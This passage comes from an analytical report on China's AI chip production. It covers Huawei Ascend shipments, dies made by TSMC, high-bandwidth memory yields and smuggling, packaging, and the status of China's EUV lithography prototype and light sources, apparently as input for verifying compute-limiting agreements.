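The two estimates near 800,000 aren't independent, because Epoch's model takes some of its inputs from SemiAnalysis. McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. Patel and colleagues give a similar range, 250,000 to 300,000, but that is for the chips that Chinese memory alone could support in 2026. McGuire may have used an earlier SemiAnalysis estimate or attached the number to the wrong year.

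Epoch's figure of 1.5 million chips for 2026 matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch cites. If IDC's first-half figure is right, Huawei would have to ship about 928,000 chips in the second half to reach 1.5 million, 62 percent more than in the first. That is plausible, since Tom's Hardware reports that full-scale shipments of one version of the Ascend 950 were due to begin only in the second half, with a target of about 750,000 for the year. Demand isn't limiting Huawei's shipments. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has no plans for large-scale exports because the company can't meet demand in China.

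Among Chinese suppliers other than Huawei, IDC gives Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 7 percent of China's market in the first half of 2026, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. Together they account for about 380,000 chips, two-thirds of Huawei's number. IDC counts chips by designer rather than by fab, so its figures can't be added to SMIC's output without knowing where each company had its chips made.

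### The dies that TSMC made

Much of Huawei's apparent manufacturing success relied on dies made in Taiwan. US export controls barred TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei, but Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through an intermediary called Sophgo. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in all. The Ascend 910B uses one such die and the 910C uses two.

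That stock was large enough to supply every Ascend shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 units in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Even if nearly half of the 2024 units were 910Cs, the two years' chips contained about 2.2 million dies. If a fifth of the dies were lost in packaging, making those chips would have required about 2.8 million, still fewer than the 2.9 million in the stock.

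Shipments through 2025 therefore don't establish a minimum for SMIC's production. McGuire suspects that TSMC may have made the vast majority of the 910B and 910C dies, or even all of them. A teardown that Epoch cites found TSMC dies in the 910C, but a teardown covers only the units opened. Patel and colleagues think SMIC was contributing by then and expected it to make dies for about 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025, many of which would have to wait for memory. Both accounts fit the shipment data. If SMIC did make that many, Huawei would have entered 2026 with a large stock of unused dies that don't appear in any sales figures.

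The Ascend 950 is better evidence of domestic capability because SMIC makes it on N+3. It has less raw arithmetic performance than the 910C, which McGuire reads as a possible sign that Chinese fabs struggle to make powerful chips in volume. Epoch's explanation is that Huawei accepted smaller dies to improve yield, which also suggests a manufacturing constraint. SMIC can make accelerators without EUV, but probably not large dies at an attractive cost.

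### Fewer chips, and weaker ones

Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 imply that Huawei makes about a quarter as many accelerators as Nvidia, but less than 4 percent as much computing capacity. The estimates are 1.5 million Huawei accelerators against 5.9 million from Nvidia, or 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million. At the upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range, Huawei's computing capacity is still only 6 percent of Nvidia's.

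The difference comes from the chips themselves. The Ascend 950 peaks at 2 petaflops (2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) in FP4, a low-precision number format, while Nvidia's B300 peaks at 13.5. In the more precise FP8 format, the 950 reaches 1 petaflop, about half as much as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Huawei does better on other measures. The 950DT, the faster version of the 950, reads 4 terabytes a second from memory, half the B300's rate. If it sells for around $20,000, as Epoch assumes, and the B300 sells for $40,000, both offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, though Nvidia offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Huawei also connects more chips into one system, with 384 Ascends in its CloudMatrix compared with 72 GPUs in Nvidia's standard rack.

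Software widens the gap in practice. Epoch reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, failed to complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site. Ascend chips have worked better for running finished models. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Ascend, and that Alibaba and Tencent offered it within hours. A treaty that limits training would therefore need to account for an Ascend chip's actual performance in training, which its peak speed may overstate.

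McGuire and Epoch both expect Nvidia's per-chip performance lead over Huawei to grow to about 17 times in 2027. Epoch's figure compares Nvidia's Rubin, at 35 petaflops in FP4, with Huawei's Ascend 950. Huawei has since moved up its next chip, the Ascend 960. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that the training version will arrive three quarters earlier than planned, which would be around the start of 2027 instead of the end. If it doubles the 950's performance, as Huawei's earlier roadmap projected, Rubin's lead over it would be about 9 times. The earlier date doesn't guarantee that Huawei can make the chip in volume, though, and the company said at the event where it announced the change that supply was falling short of demand.

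In the longer term, Huawei hopes to avoid the density limit by stacking one layer of logic on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre in its 2026 phone chip, which is partly stacked. Accelerators are much harder to stack because their dies are larger, so each is more likely to have a defect, and both dies in a pair have to work. At 70 percent yield, about half of all pairs of phone dies would be good. Epoch estimates that only about 1 percent of pairs of 8 cm² dies would be good at the same defect density, before bonding failures. The first stacked Ascend accelerator is due in 2030.

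### Made in China, on foreign machines

SMIC can make chips without TSMC, but it still depends on ASML's scanners. heise online puts China's own lithography systems at the 28 nm generation, so every 7 nm-class wafer needs an imported scanner. In *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, Hsiao (2026) writes that China also remains behind in high-end metrology, the equipment that measures and inspects features on the wafer. Multi-patterning makes this gap more serious, because a fab has to measure alignment errors to correct them.

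Chinese firms have prepared for the loss of these suppliers by buying early. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It has used some of the machines in fabs and taken others apart to copy them, partly through a toolmaker called SiCarrier. Copied tools can still contain foreign parts. Patel and colleagues cite vacuum components from the Swiss company VAT Group, which US restrictions on subsystems wouldn't stop.

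Stockpiling would help a fab keep running after it lost access to the manufacturer's parts and engineers, but nobody outside these companies knows for how long. The fab might take lasers, optics and stages from some scanners to keep others running. Its output would then fall gradually, with yields dropping first and scanners going idle later.

Huawei's complete systems depend on foreign fabs too. Patel and colleagues believe that in 2025 Huawei was still getting its data-centre processor and the switches that link Ascend chips from TSMC, through shell companies. If SMIC had to make those as well, it would have fewer wafers for accelerators.

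## Production estimates: high-bandwidth memory and packaging in China

Huawei can get more processor dies than it can use, so its accelerator output depends mainly on how much memory it can find. In 2026 it was drawing on a shrinking stock of imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM), smuggled HBM, a slower substitute, and the first small batches of HBM from Chinese factories.

### Why HBM is hard to make

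An HBM stack usually has eight or twelve DRAM dies on top of a base die that communicates with the processor. The manufacturer etches thousands of narrow holes into each DRAM wafer and fills them with copper to make through-silicon vias (TSVs), the vertical wires that connect the layers. It then grinds the wafer from about three-quarters of a millimetre down to a few hundredths, cuts out the dies, aligns them and bonds them together. Dies this thin warp and crack easily. Heat from the lower layers has to escape through the upper ones, and hot DRAM loses its stored charge faster.

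DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı* says an HBM chip has about 3,000 through-silicon vias (TSVs). If all of them had to work, no more than one via in 300,000 could be faulty for 99 percent of dies to pass this step, though spare vias relax that requirement.

Stacking then compounds the losses. If each layer succeeds with probability p, a stack of n layers works with probability pⁿ. At 95.6 percent per layer, about 70 percent of eight-layer stacks work. At 85 percent per layer, 27 percent of eight-layer stacks and 14 percent of twelve-layer stacks would work.

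HBM requires less advanced lithography. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* noted in 2024 that leading manufacturers often use established DRAM processes for HBM2E and HBM3. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, builds HBM3 on a 16 nm-class process without EUV, and Micron didn't need EUV even for the newer HBM3E. Sky News Arabia's *هواوي تكشف عن شريحة ذاكرة جديدة لمنافسة عمالقة الـ AI*, which relays a Bloomberg report, therefore goes too far in calling EUV machines necessary for HBM. Later generations may still be expensive to make with DUV alone, because denser DRAM needs more multi-patterning.

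CXMT's yields suggest that stacking is harder than making a modern DRAM die, contrary to the same 2024 article. Zuhair reports a claimed yield of around 80 percent for CXMT's DDR5, the current standard for ordinary computer memory, while its HBM yields are below a third. Manufacturers can test dies before stacking them, so much of that difference probably comes from making the through-silicon vias, thinning the dies and bonding them. DonanımHaber reports trouble with the vias and with aligning and bonding the layers.

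### What Chinese memory makers can produce

Announcements about Chinese HBM have tended to come before actual production. In August 2024, Tom's Hardware relayed a report that CXMT had begun mass-producing HBM2, but in 2026 the US House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that CXMT had not begun mass-producing any HBM. CXMT reportedly sent HBM3 samples to Huawei in 2025, and DigiTimes relayed claims that its yield was only slightly below Samsung's. The company planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026, but *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* (Mujtaba) reported a delay to the second half of the year.

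CXMT has since moved on to HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes an early production run that Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon were evaluating. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from October 2026, puts the share of usable chips at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. One of Reuters' sources said the chips performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. The Investor reports that CXMT expected to begin limited production by the end of the year and hadn't disclosed whether any customer had qualified the memory. Its sources put CXMT three to five years behind the leaders.

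These yields come from anonymous sources, but the reports agree fairly well. DonanımHaber reports that CXMT's yield for eight-layer HBM3 is 25 to 30 percent before quality checks and about 20 percent after them.

No other Chinese company is clearly ahead of CXMT:

| Company | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| YMTC | Makes flash memory and is testing ordinary DRAM; no HBM production |
| XMC | Has been building an HBM line for 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024; no confirmed output |
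| Fujian Jinhua | Limited HBM2E, mainly for verification and niche uses |
| SwaySure | Still building its DRAM line |
| Huawei | Designs its own memory but doesn't name the manufacturer |

Most of these entries come from Tom's Hardware. The Jinhua entry follows TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026), though Tom's Hardware doubts that Jinhua makes any HBM.

Huawei is also preparing a paper for a chip conference in February 2027. World Journal's *華為研發新HBM晶片 標榜性能超越韓廠* describes a design with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4, that bonds five whole wafers together. Whole-wafer bonding allows finer connections, but it prevents the manufacturer from discarding bad dies before stacking. If 80 percent of the dies on each wafer worked, only about a third of the five-layer stacks would work, unless the design could tolerate faulty dies. Companies often present designs at such conferences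 long before they can manufacture them, so the paper isn't evidence that Huawei can supply this memory.

All of this production relies on foreign equipment. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) lists ASML's immersion scanners and tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. It also cites an analysis that CXMT had probably stockpiled enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. Patel and colleagues add that CXMT could still buy leading TSV equipment from Japan. They consider restrictions on the newest bonding machines less important, because older machines can do the same work, though more slowly. Tom's Hardware reports that Naura and other Chinese toolmakers are developing machines to assemble the stacks.

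### How long the imported stock will last

Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired about 13 million HBM stacks from abroad. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between when the US announced restrictions in December 2024 and when it enforced them. Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million accelerators.

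Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by the end of 2025, but judging by their own shipment figures, it seems to have lasted longer. If the older 910B uses four stacks, Huawei's 2025 shipments contained about 5.8 million stacks. Its 2024 shipments contained 2 to 3 million, depending on how many were 910Cs. That would leave 4 to 5 million stacks, enough for 500,000 to 640,000 more 910Cs before subtracting packaging losses and the stacks other Chinese companies used. Epoch AI estimates that the remainder, along with HBM smuggled in 2025, could support about 430,000 910Cs in 2026, and models the stock as used up by the end of that year. In late November 2026, SBS's *중국 화웨이, 삼성·하이닉스 따라잡을 새 HBM 공개 준비*, also citing Bloomberg, described China's stock of foreign HBM as nearly exhausted.

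Smuggling could replace some of it. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that packaging firms outside mainland China attach Korean HBM to nearly useless processors so that export rules treat the package as a weak chip. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to workshops in mainland China, where technicians melt the solder and remove the memory, cracking or warping many stacks. SemiAnalysis had thought an earlier version of this trade was over in 2025. The new report gives no volumes, and Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled stacks would support only 80,000 accelerators in 2026.

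Prices are independent evidence of a shortage. A Shenzhen broker said the price of an HBM3E unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If each unit is a 24 GB stack, the 144 GB in an Ascend 950DT would cost about $24,000. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the indicated price of a 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. That is nearly twice the $20,000 that Epoch assumed. At this price, the 950DT offers about half as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

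### The scarcer part sets the limit

An accelerator needs both processor dies and memory, so the scarcer of the two limits output:

accelerators = min(good logic dies ÷ dies per chip, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Patel and colleagues forecast that Chinese fabs could make enough dies in 2026 for more than 5 million 910Cs, which have two dies each, but that CXMT would make only about 2 million HBM stacks. Without imported memory, that gives

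min(10,000,000 ÷ 2, 2,000,000 ÷ 8) = min(5,000,000, 250,000) = 250,000

Memory supply limits this total, so another 10 million dies would not raise it, but every eight extra stacks would add one accelerator. The total is also a maximum. If 30 percent of packages failed, the same parts would make 175,000 working accelerators.

AI Frontiers is much more optimistic about Chinese memory. It estimates 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for about 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each and a 70 percent packaging yield. The accelerator figure is right only if "dies" means finished stacks, since 7 million × 0.7 ÷ 8 is about 610,000. Seven million individual dies would make fewer than 900,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for about 77,000 accelerators at the same yield. AI Frontiers calls its estimate highly uncertain.

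Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 is higher because it includes imported memory and chips without true HBM:

| Memory source | Accelerator | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower Chinese memory | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Imported stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT, 96 GB version | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 950DT | 80,000 |

Chinese HBM accounts for 16 percent of the total, and even that share looks too high. It is based on the assumption that CXMT and XMC together supplied about 23 million gigabytes in 2026. Yet Tom's Hardware wrote in late November that no Chinese manufacturer could produce HBM in volume, and XMC had no confirmed output. Even if neither company had delivered any, Epoch's total would still be 1.26 million. Huawei's shipments in 2026 are therefore poor evidence of China's ability to make HBM. Huawei's output in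 2027, without the imported stock, will be more informative.

### Advanced packaging

Chinese companies have to package both the memory and the finished accelerator. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron stack their own HBM, but Patel and colleagues describe Chinese packaging firms such as JCET and Tongfu building capacity to stack CXMT's wafers. CXMT plans to use SK Hynix's stacking method, according to DigiTimes' *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap*. It melts the solder between the layers and then fills the gaps with a protective compound.

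CXMT is also building a packaging plant in Shanghai for at least $2.5 billion. Tom's Hardware reports a planned capacity of about 30,000 "units" a month but doesn't define a unit. If a unit is a stack, the plant could package about 360,000 stacks a year, enough for only 45,000 eight-stack accelerators. If it is a wafer with, say, 500 dies, the plant could process enough dies for 22 million stacks a year before yield losses. An inspector would need to know what a unit is before using the plant's capacity to check a declaration.

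Joining memory to processors seems to be less of a problem. Patel and colleagues counted 653,000 910C shipments in 2025, each with two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, so Huawei's packaging partners can already work at that scale. Their yield is less certain. AI Frontiers assumes 70 percent, which would correspond to a 96.5 percent success rate for each of the ten parts.

Packaging will become harder if Huawei follows its roadmap. Epoch calculates that the roadmap calls for four times the performance per chip by 2028, while Huawei's manufacturing process will improve transistor density by only about 20 percent. Most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more of them. If performance rises in proportion to transistor count, a package would need about seven dies of today's size instead of two. With eight memory stacks and the same success rate per part, the packaging yield would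 fall from 70 to 59 percent, and each failure would waste more silicon.

### Using less HBM

Huawei's most important workaround is the 950PR, which probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones. Huawei and Tom's Hardware both call this memory HBM. Epoch disagrees because the chip's memory bandwidth is only 1.6 terabytes a second, half that of the 910C, and because the memory is too far from the processor to be HBM in an image that appears to show the package.

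The slower memory matters less when a model is processing a user's prompt, because the chip does many calculations for each byte it reads. To generate an answer for a single user, the chip must read the whole model for each word fragment. With a 70-gigabyte model, this would take about 44 milliseconds on the 950PR, compared with 21 on an H100. Huawei therefore intends the 950PR for prompts and reserves HBM for the 950DT, which can also train models. When Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, they were considering it as a general replacement for HBM.

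This workaround makes HBM a weaker check on declared production. If Epoch is right about the 950PR, counting every HBM stack in China would put no upper bound on half of Huawei's 2026 output. Inspectors would also have to count processor dies or finished packages.

Huawei can also put less HBM on each chip. The memory in 160,000 950DTs with 144 GB each would be enough for 240,000 of the 96 GB version. A model that no longer fits on one chip can run across several, and Huawei's large clusters, such as the 384-chip CloudMatrix, make this easier. But larger clusters don't increase the number of chips, and McGuire calculates that even in his aggressive scenario Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027.

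### Will memory remain the limit?

Epoch expects memory to limit Huawei for the next few years and then to matter less. It projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, while Nvidia's computing performance per gigabyte will rise from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's computing capacity in 2026 and 100 times in 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. Huawei's memory shortage could therefore ease considerably while the computing capacity it produces stays around 1 percent of Nvidia's.

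There are good reasons to expect China's HBM shortage to ease. CXMT has three fabs that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and Wccftech cites a Korean report that CXMT plans to use a fifth of its production, about 60,000 wafers, for HBM3. If that is a monthly figure and each wafer holds 500 dies, those wafers could make 45 million eight-layer stacks a year with no losses. Even at a 25 percent yield, they would make about 11 million, enough for 1.4 million accelerators. Raising the yield to SK Hynix's 70 percent would produce 2.8 times as many stacks from the same wafers. Chinese customers may also accept memory that Nvidia would reject, since they have few alternatives.

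CXMT may take longer to produce HBM than its plans suggest. Its stacking capacity has to grow with its wafer supply, and its stockpile of equipment may last only until 2027. It also has a strong commercial reason to keep making ordinary DRAM, since its gross margin was almost 85 percent in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that its share prospectus lists no HBM project. Beijing could push CXMT to make HBM, but low yields would still waste wafers that the company could otherwise sell at a large profit.

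Memory will probably limit China's production of HBM-equipped accelerators through 2027. After that, it looks like a weaker chokepoint than EUV lithography, because CXMT already has most of the machines it needs. Its main problem is low yield, which a manufacturer can improve with practice, but experience with DUV scanners won't give China an EUV machine.

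## Case reports: China's attempt to build an EUV scanner

Chinese engineers have reportedly built a machine that generates extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, but nobody has reported a working chip made with it. If they turned it into a production tool, Chinese fabs could print their finest layers in one exposure instead of several, and ASML's sales records would no longer cover every EUV scanner. Most public information about the project comes from anonymous sources, company websites and trade-fair displays.

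### The Shenzhen prototype

The fullest account is Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025). Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The team failed to match the size of ASML's scanners, which are about as big as a school bus, then built a machine many times larger to get more power. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor. It generated EUV light but was still being tested and had not made working chips.

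The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Both dates refer to making chips on a prototype, which is much easier to achieve than mass production. heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* blurs this distinction when it describes plans for Chinese chipmakers to produce semiconductors with EUV from 2028.

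The machine is also only partly Chinese. The team salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others secondhand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the buyer's identity. One of the two main sources and another person said the machine contained export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it wasn't aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. About 100 recent graduates work on copying parts from EUV and DUV machines, and a camera at each desk records how they take the parts apart and put them back together.

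The central facts therefore rest on two anonymous people. A third confirmed that Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved, and Reuters found documents, including recruitment policies, patent filings and auction listings for older ASML equipment, that support some of the background. The Chinese government and Huawei didn't respond. The Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, criticised the use of unnamed sources but, as Asia Times points out, did not deny that the laboratory exists. The insiders could well be right that the machine emits light, but they gave no figures for its power, mirror quality or running time, so their account can't show how close it is to production.

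Later reports add little. TrendForce (2026) wrote in September 2026 that the machine had still made no working chip, but it was repeating what Reuters had found nine months earlier. In October, the Huawei executive Richard Yu told foreign journalists that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). His statement confirms on the record that China is working on EUV, but not that the prototype works.

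Some other claims are much weaker. 陳's *ASML首遭中國技術挑戰！繞道LDP技術點亮國產EUV原型機！* relays a July 2026 report by the Indian broadcaster WION that the Shenzhen machine is entirely domestic, which contradicts Reuters' reporting that it uses salvaged and Japanese parts. In March 2025, Chinese media carried claims that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that no primary source ever confirmed these claims.

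### Four milestones

News about Chinese EUV often treats any sign of progress as a step just short of production. It helps to separate four milestones:

| Milestone | What it requires | Chinese progress reported by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Light | A source that emits at 13.5 nm | Several laboratories, and the Shenzhen prototype |
| First exposure | Source, mirrors, mask and stages that together print a pattern in resist | No confirmed report from a complete scanner |
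| Working chip | Many layers that line up, with few enough defects for the circuit to run | None; official target 2028 |
| Volume production | Thousands of good wafers a month from scanners that run most of the time | None |

A team can pass the first three milestones while exposing wafers slowly, using DUV for most layers, and picking the one die that works out of hundreds. Volume production allows none of this. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, made a similar point in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). He said the Korean company Esol, which develops EUV sources for inspection equipment, could also truthfully claim to have built a source and printed a pattern, but that this would mean little for commercial production.

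ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, and chipmakers first sold chips made with its EUV machines around 2019. Chinese engineers are starting with more knowledge than ASML had, including that commercial EUV is possible, but producing light with a prototype is only the first milestone.

### The light source

ASML's source hits each tin droplet with two laser pulses. The first flattens the droplet into a disc, and the second turns the disc into plasma. Hardwareluxx's *China präsentiert EUV-Laser-Prototyp* reports that this happens 50,000 times a second and that the laser delivers tens of thousands of watts. A curved mirror called the collector gathers part of the plasma's light and sends it through the intermediate focus, the point where it passes from the source into the rest of the scanner.

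In October 2026, the startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype source of this type at an industry fair in Shanghai. *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) reports that the company grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University and that SMIC Capital is among its investors. Langdao's website lists a 1,000-watt laser with up to 20,000 pulses a second, more than 15 watts of EUV light, and more than 100 hours of continuous operation. Staff at the fair said the source could already be used in exposure tests but would need another three to five years to reach mass production.

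No outsider has confirmed these figures. Langdao didn't switch the source on at the fair, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, which summarises reporting by Tom's Hardware. The company also says 90 percent of the components are domestic, but not whether that is by number or by value. It is developing a more powerful source, which has only reached proof of principle.

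Langdao's 15 watts can't be compared directly with ASML's figures either. ASML measures power at the intermediate focus, after some of the light has missed the collector or been absorbed by it. Tom's Hardware infers that Langdao measured at the plasma, because the company has not shown a complete collection system. Langdao's claim that it converts more than 2 percent of the laser's energy into EUV light supports that inference. Two percent of the laser's 1,000 watts is 20 watts, which leaves little room for collector losses.

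To see the difference, suppose that a collector catches 80 percent of the light and reflects 45 percent of what it catches, and that the gas and filters before the focus let 85 percent through. These are illustrative values, but they give

15 W × 0.80 × 0.45 × 0.85 ≈ 4.6 W

at the intermediate focus. In 2018 and 2019, ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts for commercial production. That is 17 times Langdao's headline figure but 54 times this estimate. Tom's Hardware adds that ASML's earlier sources, at 125 to 150 watts, were far from enough for high-volume manufacturing. ASML has since passed 600 watts, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*.

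With the same losses, a source needs about 820 watts at the plasma to deliver 250 watts at the intermediate focus. That takes a laser of about 41,000 watts at 2 percent efficiency, or about 15,000 watts at 5.5 percent, which Asia Times gives as the commercial standard. Langdao therefore needs a much stronger laser, a better way of hitting the tin, and a way to keep the extra debris off the collector.

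Continuous running time is only part of what a fab needs to know. Uptime also depends on how long each repair takes:

uptime = running time ÷ (running time + repair time)

A source that runs for 100 hours and then needs a day of maintenance is available 81 percent of the time, or 37 percent if the maintenance takes a week. A 100-hour run at low power is also weak evidence of how reliably a source dozens of times stronger would run, because more plasma produces more heat and tin debris.

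Companies and officials have reasons to present early results favourably. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, told Jo that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that prototypes help attract funding. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* also warns that China's large state investments often produce duplicated projects and politically favoured ones that don't work. The figures on Langdao's website, however, are modest and don't amount to a claim that the company has caught up.

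### Other ways to make EUV light

Chinese researchers are pursuing several other EUV light sources, partly to avoid copying ASML's laser. Asia Times describes a team led by Lin Nan, a former ASML scientist who returned to China in 2021. The team replaced the carbon dioxide laser with a solid-state one, which Chinese industry already makes in quantity. The team converted 3.42 percent of the laser's energy into EUV light, slightly more than the 3.2 percent a Dutch research centre reached in a comparable experiment in 2019. The team thinks 6 percent is possible in theory.

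That is a strong laboratory result, but efficiency is not power. The laser's pulses carried up to 0.6 joules, so firing them 50,000 times a second would take

0.6 J × 50,000 per second = 30,000 W

of average laser power. Asia Times compares the power of the team's laser to that of a device for removing tattoos. Reuters named Lin among the experts China had recruited, but Asia Times found no public evidence connecting him to the Shenzhen laboratory.

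A second team, led by Zhao Yongpeng at Harbin Institute of Technology, uses laser-assisted discharge-produced plasma, in which a laser vaporises tin and a high-voltage current then passes through the vapour. The current does much of the heating, so the laser can be smaller. Chinese media put the output at around 100 watts, which would be well above Langdao's, but power figures from different teams are only comparable if they were measured at the same point. Analysts cited by Asia Times say this type of source is hard to scale up because its electrodes sit close to the plasma and must withstand its heat. WION claimed that the Shenzhen prototype uses this method, but Reuters did not say which method it uses.

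Tsinghua University has proposed using a particle accelerator instead. Electrons circling in a ring would form bunches shorter than the wavelength of the light, so that they emit in step. N electrons emitting in step produce N² times the power of one electron, rather than the N times they would produce independently. Such a ring could in principle give strong, steady light without any tin debris. Tom's Hardware puts its circumference at 100 to 150 metres, or up to 48 metres across, and describes it as an academic project.

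Even if any of these light sources worked, China would still not have a scanner, because they all need the same mirrors to carry the light to the wafer.

### Mirrors

EUV mirrors consist of dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Even a very good one absorbs about 30 percent of the light that hits it. Suppose the light bounces off eleven surfaces between the intermediate focus and the wafer, counting the mask, and each reflects 65 percent. The fraction that arrives is

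0.65¹¹ ≈ 0.009

or less than 1 percent. If each surface reflected only 60 percent, the wafer would receive almost 60 percent less light. Small flaws in coating the mirrors can therefore cancel out large gains in the source.

The surfaces also have to be extraordinarily smooth, because bumps scatter light into parts of the pattern that should stay dark. For small bumps, the fraction that a mirror scatters is roughly

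S = (4πσ / λ)²

where σ is the average roughness and λ is the wavelength. Hardwareluxx gives a limit of 20 picometres for Zeiss's newest mirrors, about a tenth of the width of an atom. This is possible because roughness is an average over many atoms. At 20 picometres, a mirror scatters about 0.03 percent of EUV light. At ten times that roughness it scatters 3.5 percent, and six such mirrors in a row would scatter about 19 percent. The same rough mirror would scatter less than 0.02 percent of the 193 nm light in a DUV scanner, so experience with DUV optics is only a partial preparation.

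Reuters' sources said the prototype lagged behind ASML's machines largely because the team had struggled to obtain optics like those from Zeiss. One of them said the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics made the prototype operational by getting EUV light into its optical system, but that the optics still needed significant refinement. The institute has offered "uncapped" salaries to lithography researchers with doctorates, which suggests that much work remains.

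Zeiss takes months to make a mirror. Even if the Changchun institute matched Zeiss's quality, China would need many sets of mirrors to equip a fab.

Because of mirror losses, a scanner with a weak source would expose wafers slowly. A common dose for EUV resist is about 30 millijoules per square centimetre, or 21 joules for a whole wafer. If other losses halve the light that gets past the mirrors, a 250-watt source could expose one layer in about 19 seconds. A source with 4.6 watts at the intermediate focus would take almost 18 minutes. For a chip with ten EUV layers, a machine with that weaker source could process about eight wafers a day, or 250 a month, running nonstop.

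Two hundred and fifty wafers a month would be useless to TSMC but more than enough to make a working chip. A low-power source therefore wouldn't stop China from reaching its 2028 target if the mirrors and alignment were good enough, though it would be a serious obstacle to volume production. China could compensate by building more scanners, but each would need its own mirrors, which seem to be the hardest part to make.

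### Stages, vacuum and metrology

A scanner exposes a wafer one small field at a time, moving the mask and the wafer in opposite directions while a narrow band of light sweeps across them. Because the optics shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size, the mask stage has to move four times as fast as the wafer stage and stay synchronised with it to within nanometres. Nikon specifies that one of its production immersion scanners can process at least 280 wafers an hour with 96 exposures on each, or about 7.5 exposures a second, including the time to swap wafers. Patterns printed by two of these machines line up to within 2.1 nm.

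EUV stages have to work this precisely in a vacuum, where they can't float on a cushion of air as many other precision stages do, so ASML levitates them with magnets. Every cable, motor and lubricant in the chamber can also release vapour that contaminates the mirrors. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that the Shenzhen team would have made meaningful progress if its light source was powerful enough, reliable and didn't produce too much contamination.

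Measurement inside the scanner is just as demanding. Sensors have to find the marks left by earlier layers and map the height of the wafer. The image stays sharp over a depth of roughly

λ / NA² = 13.5 / 0.33² ≈ 124 nm

so a bump far thinner than a human hair can blur the pattern.

Reuters' account gives no details of the prototype's stages, vacuum system or sensors. This omission is weak evidence in either direction, since the project is secret and Reuters' sources talked mainly about light and optics. The salvaged ASML parts and the Nikon and Canon components suggest that the team has relied on foreign precision engineering for at least some of the machine. China's new DUV scanners also need stages and alignment, so they provide better public evidence on both.

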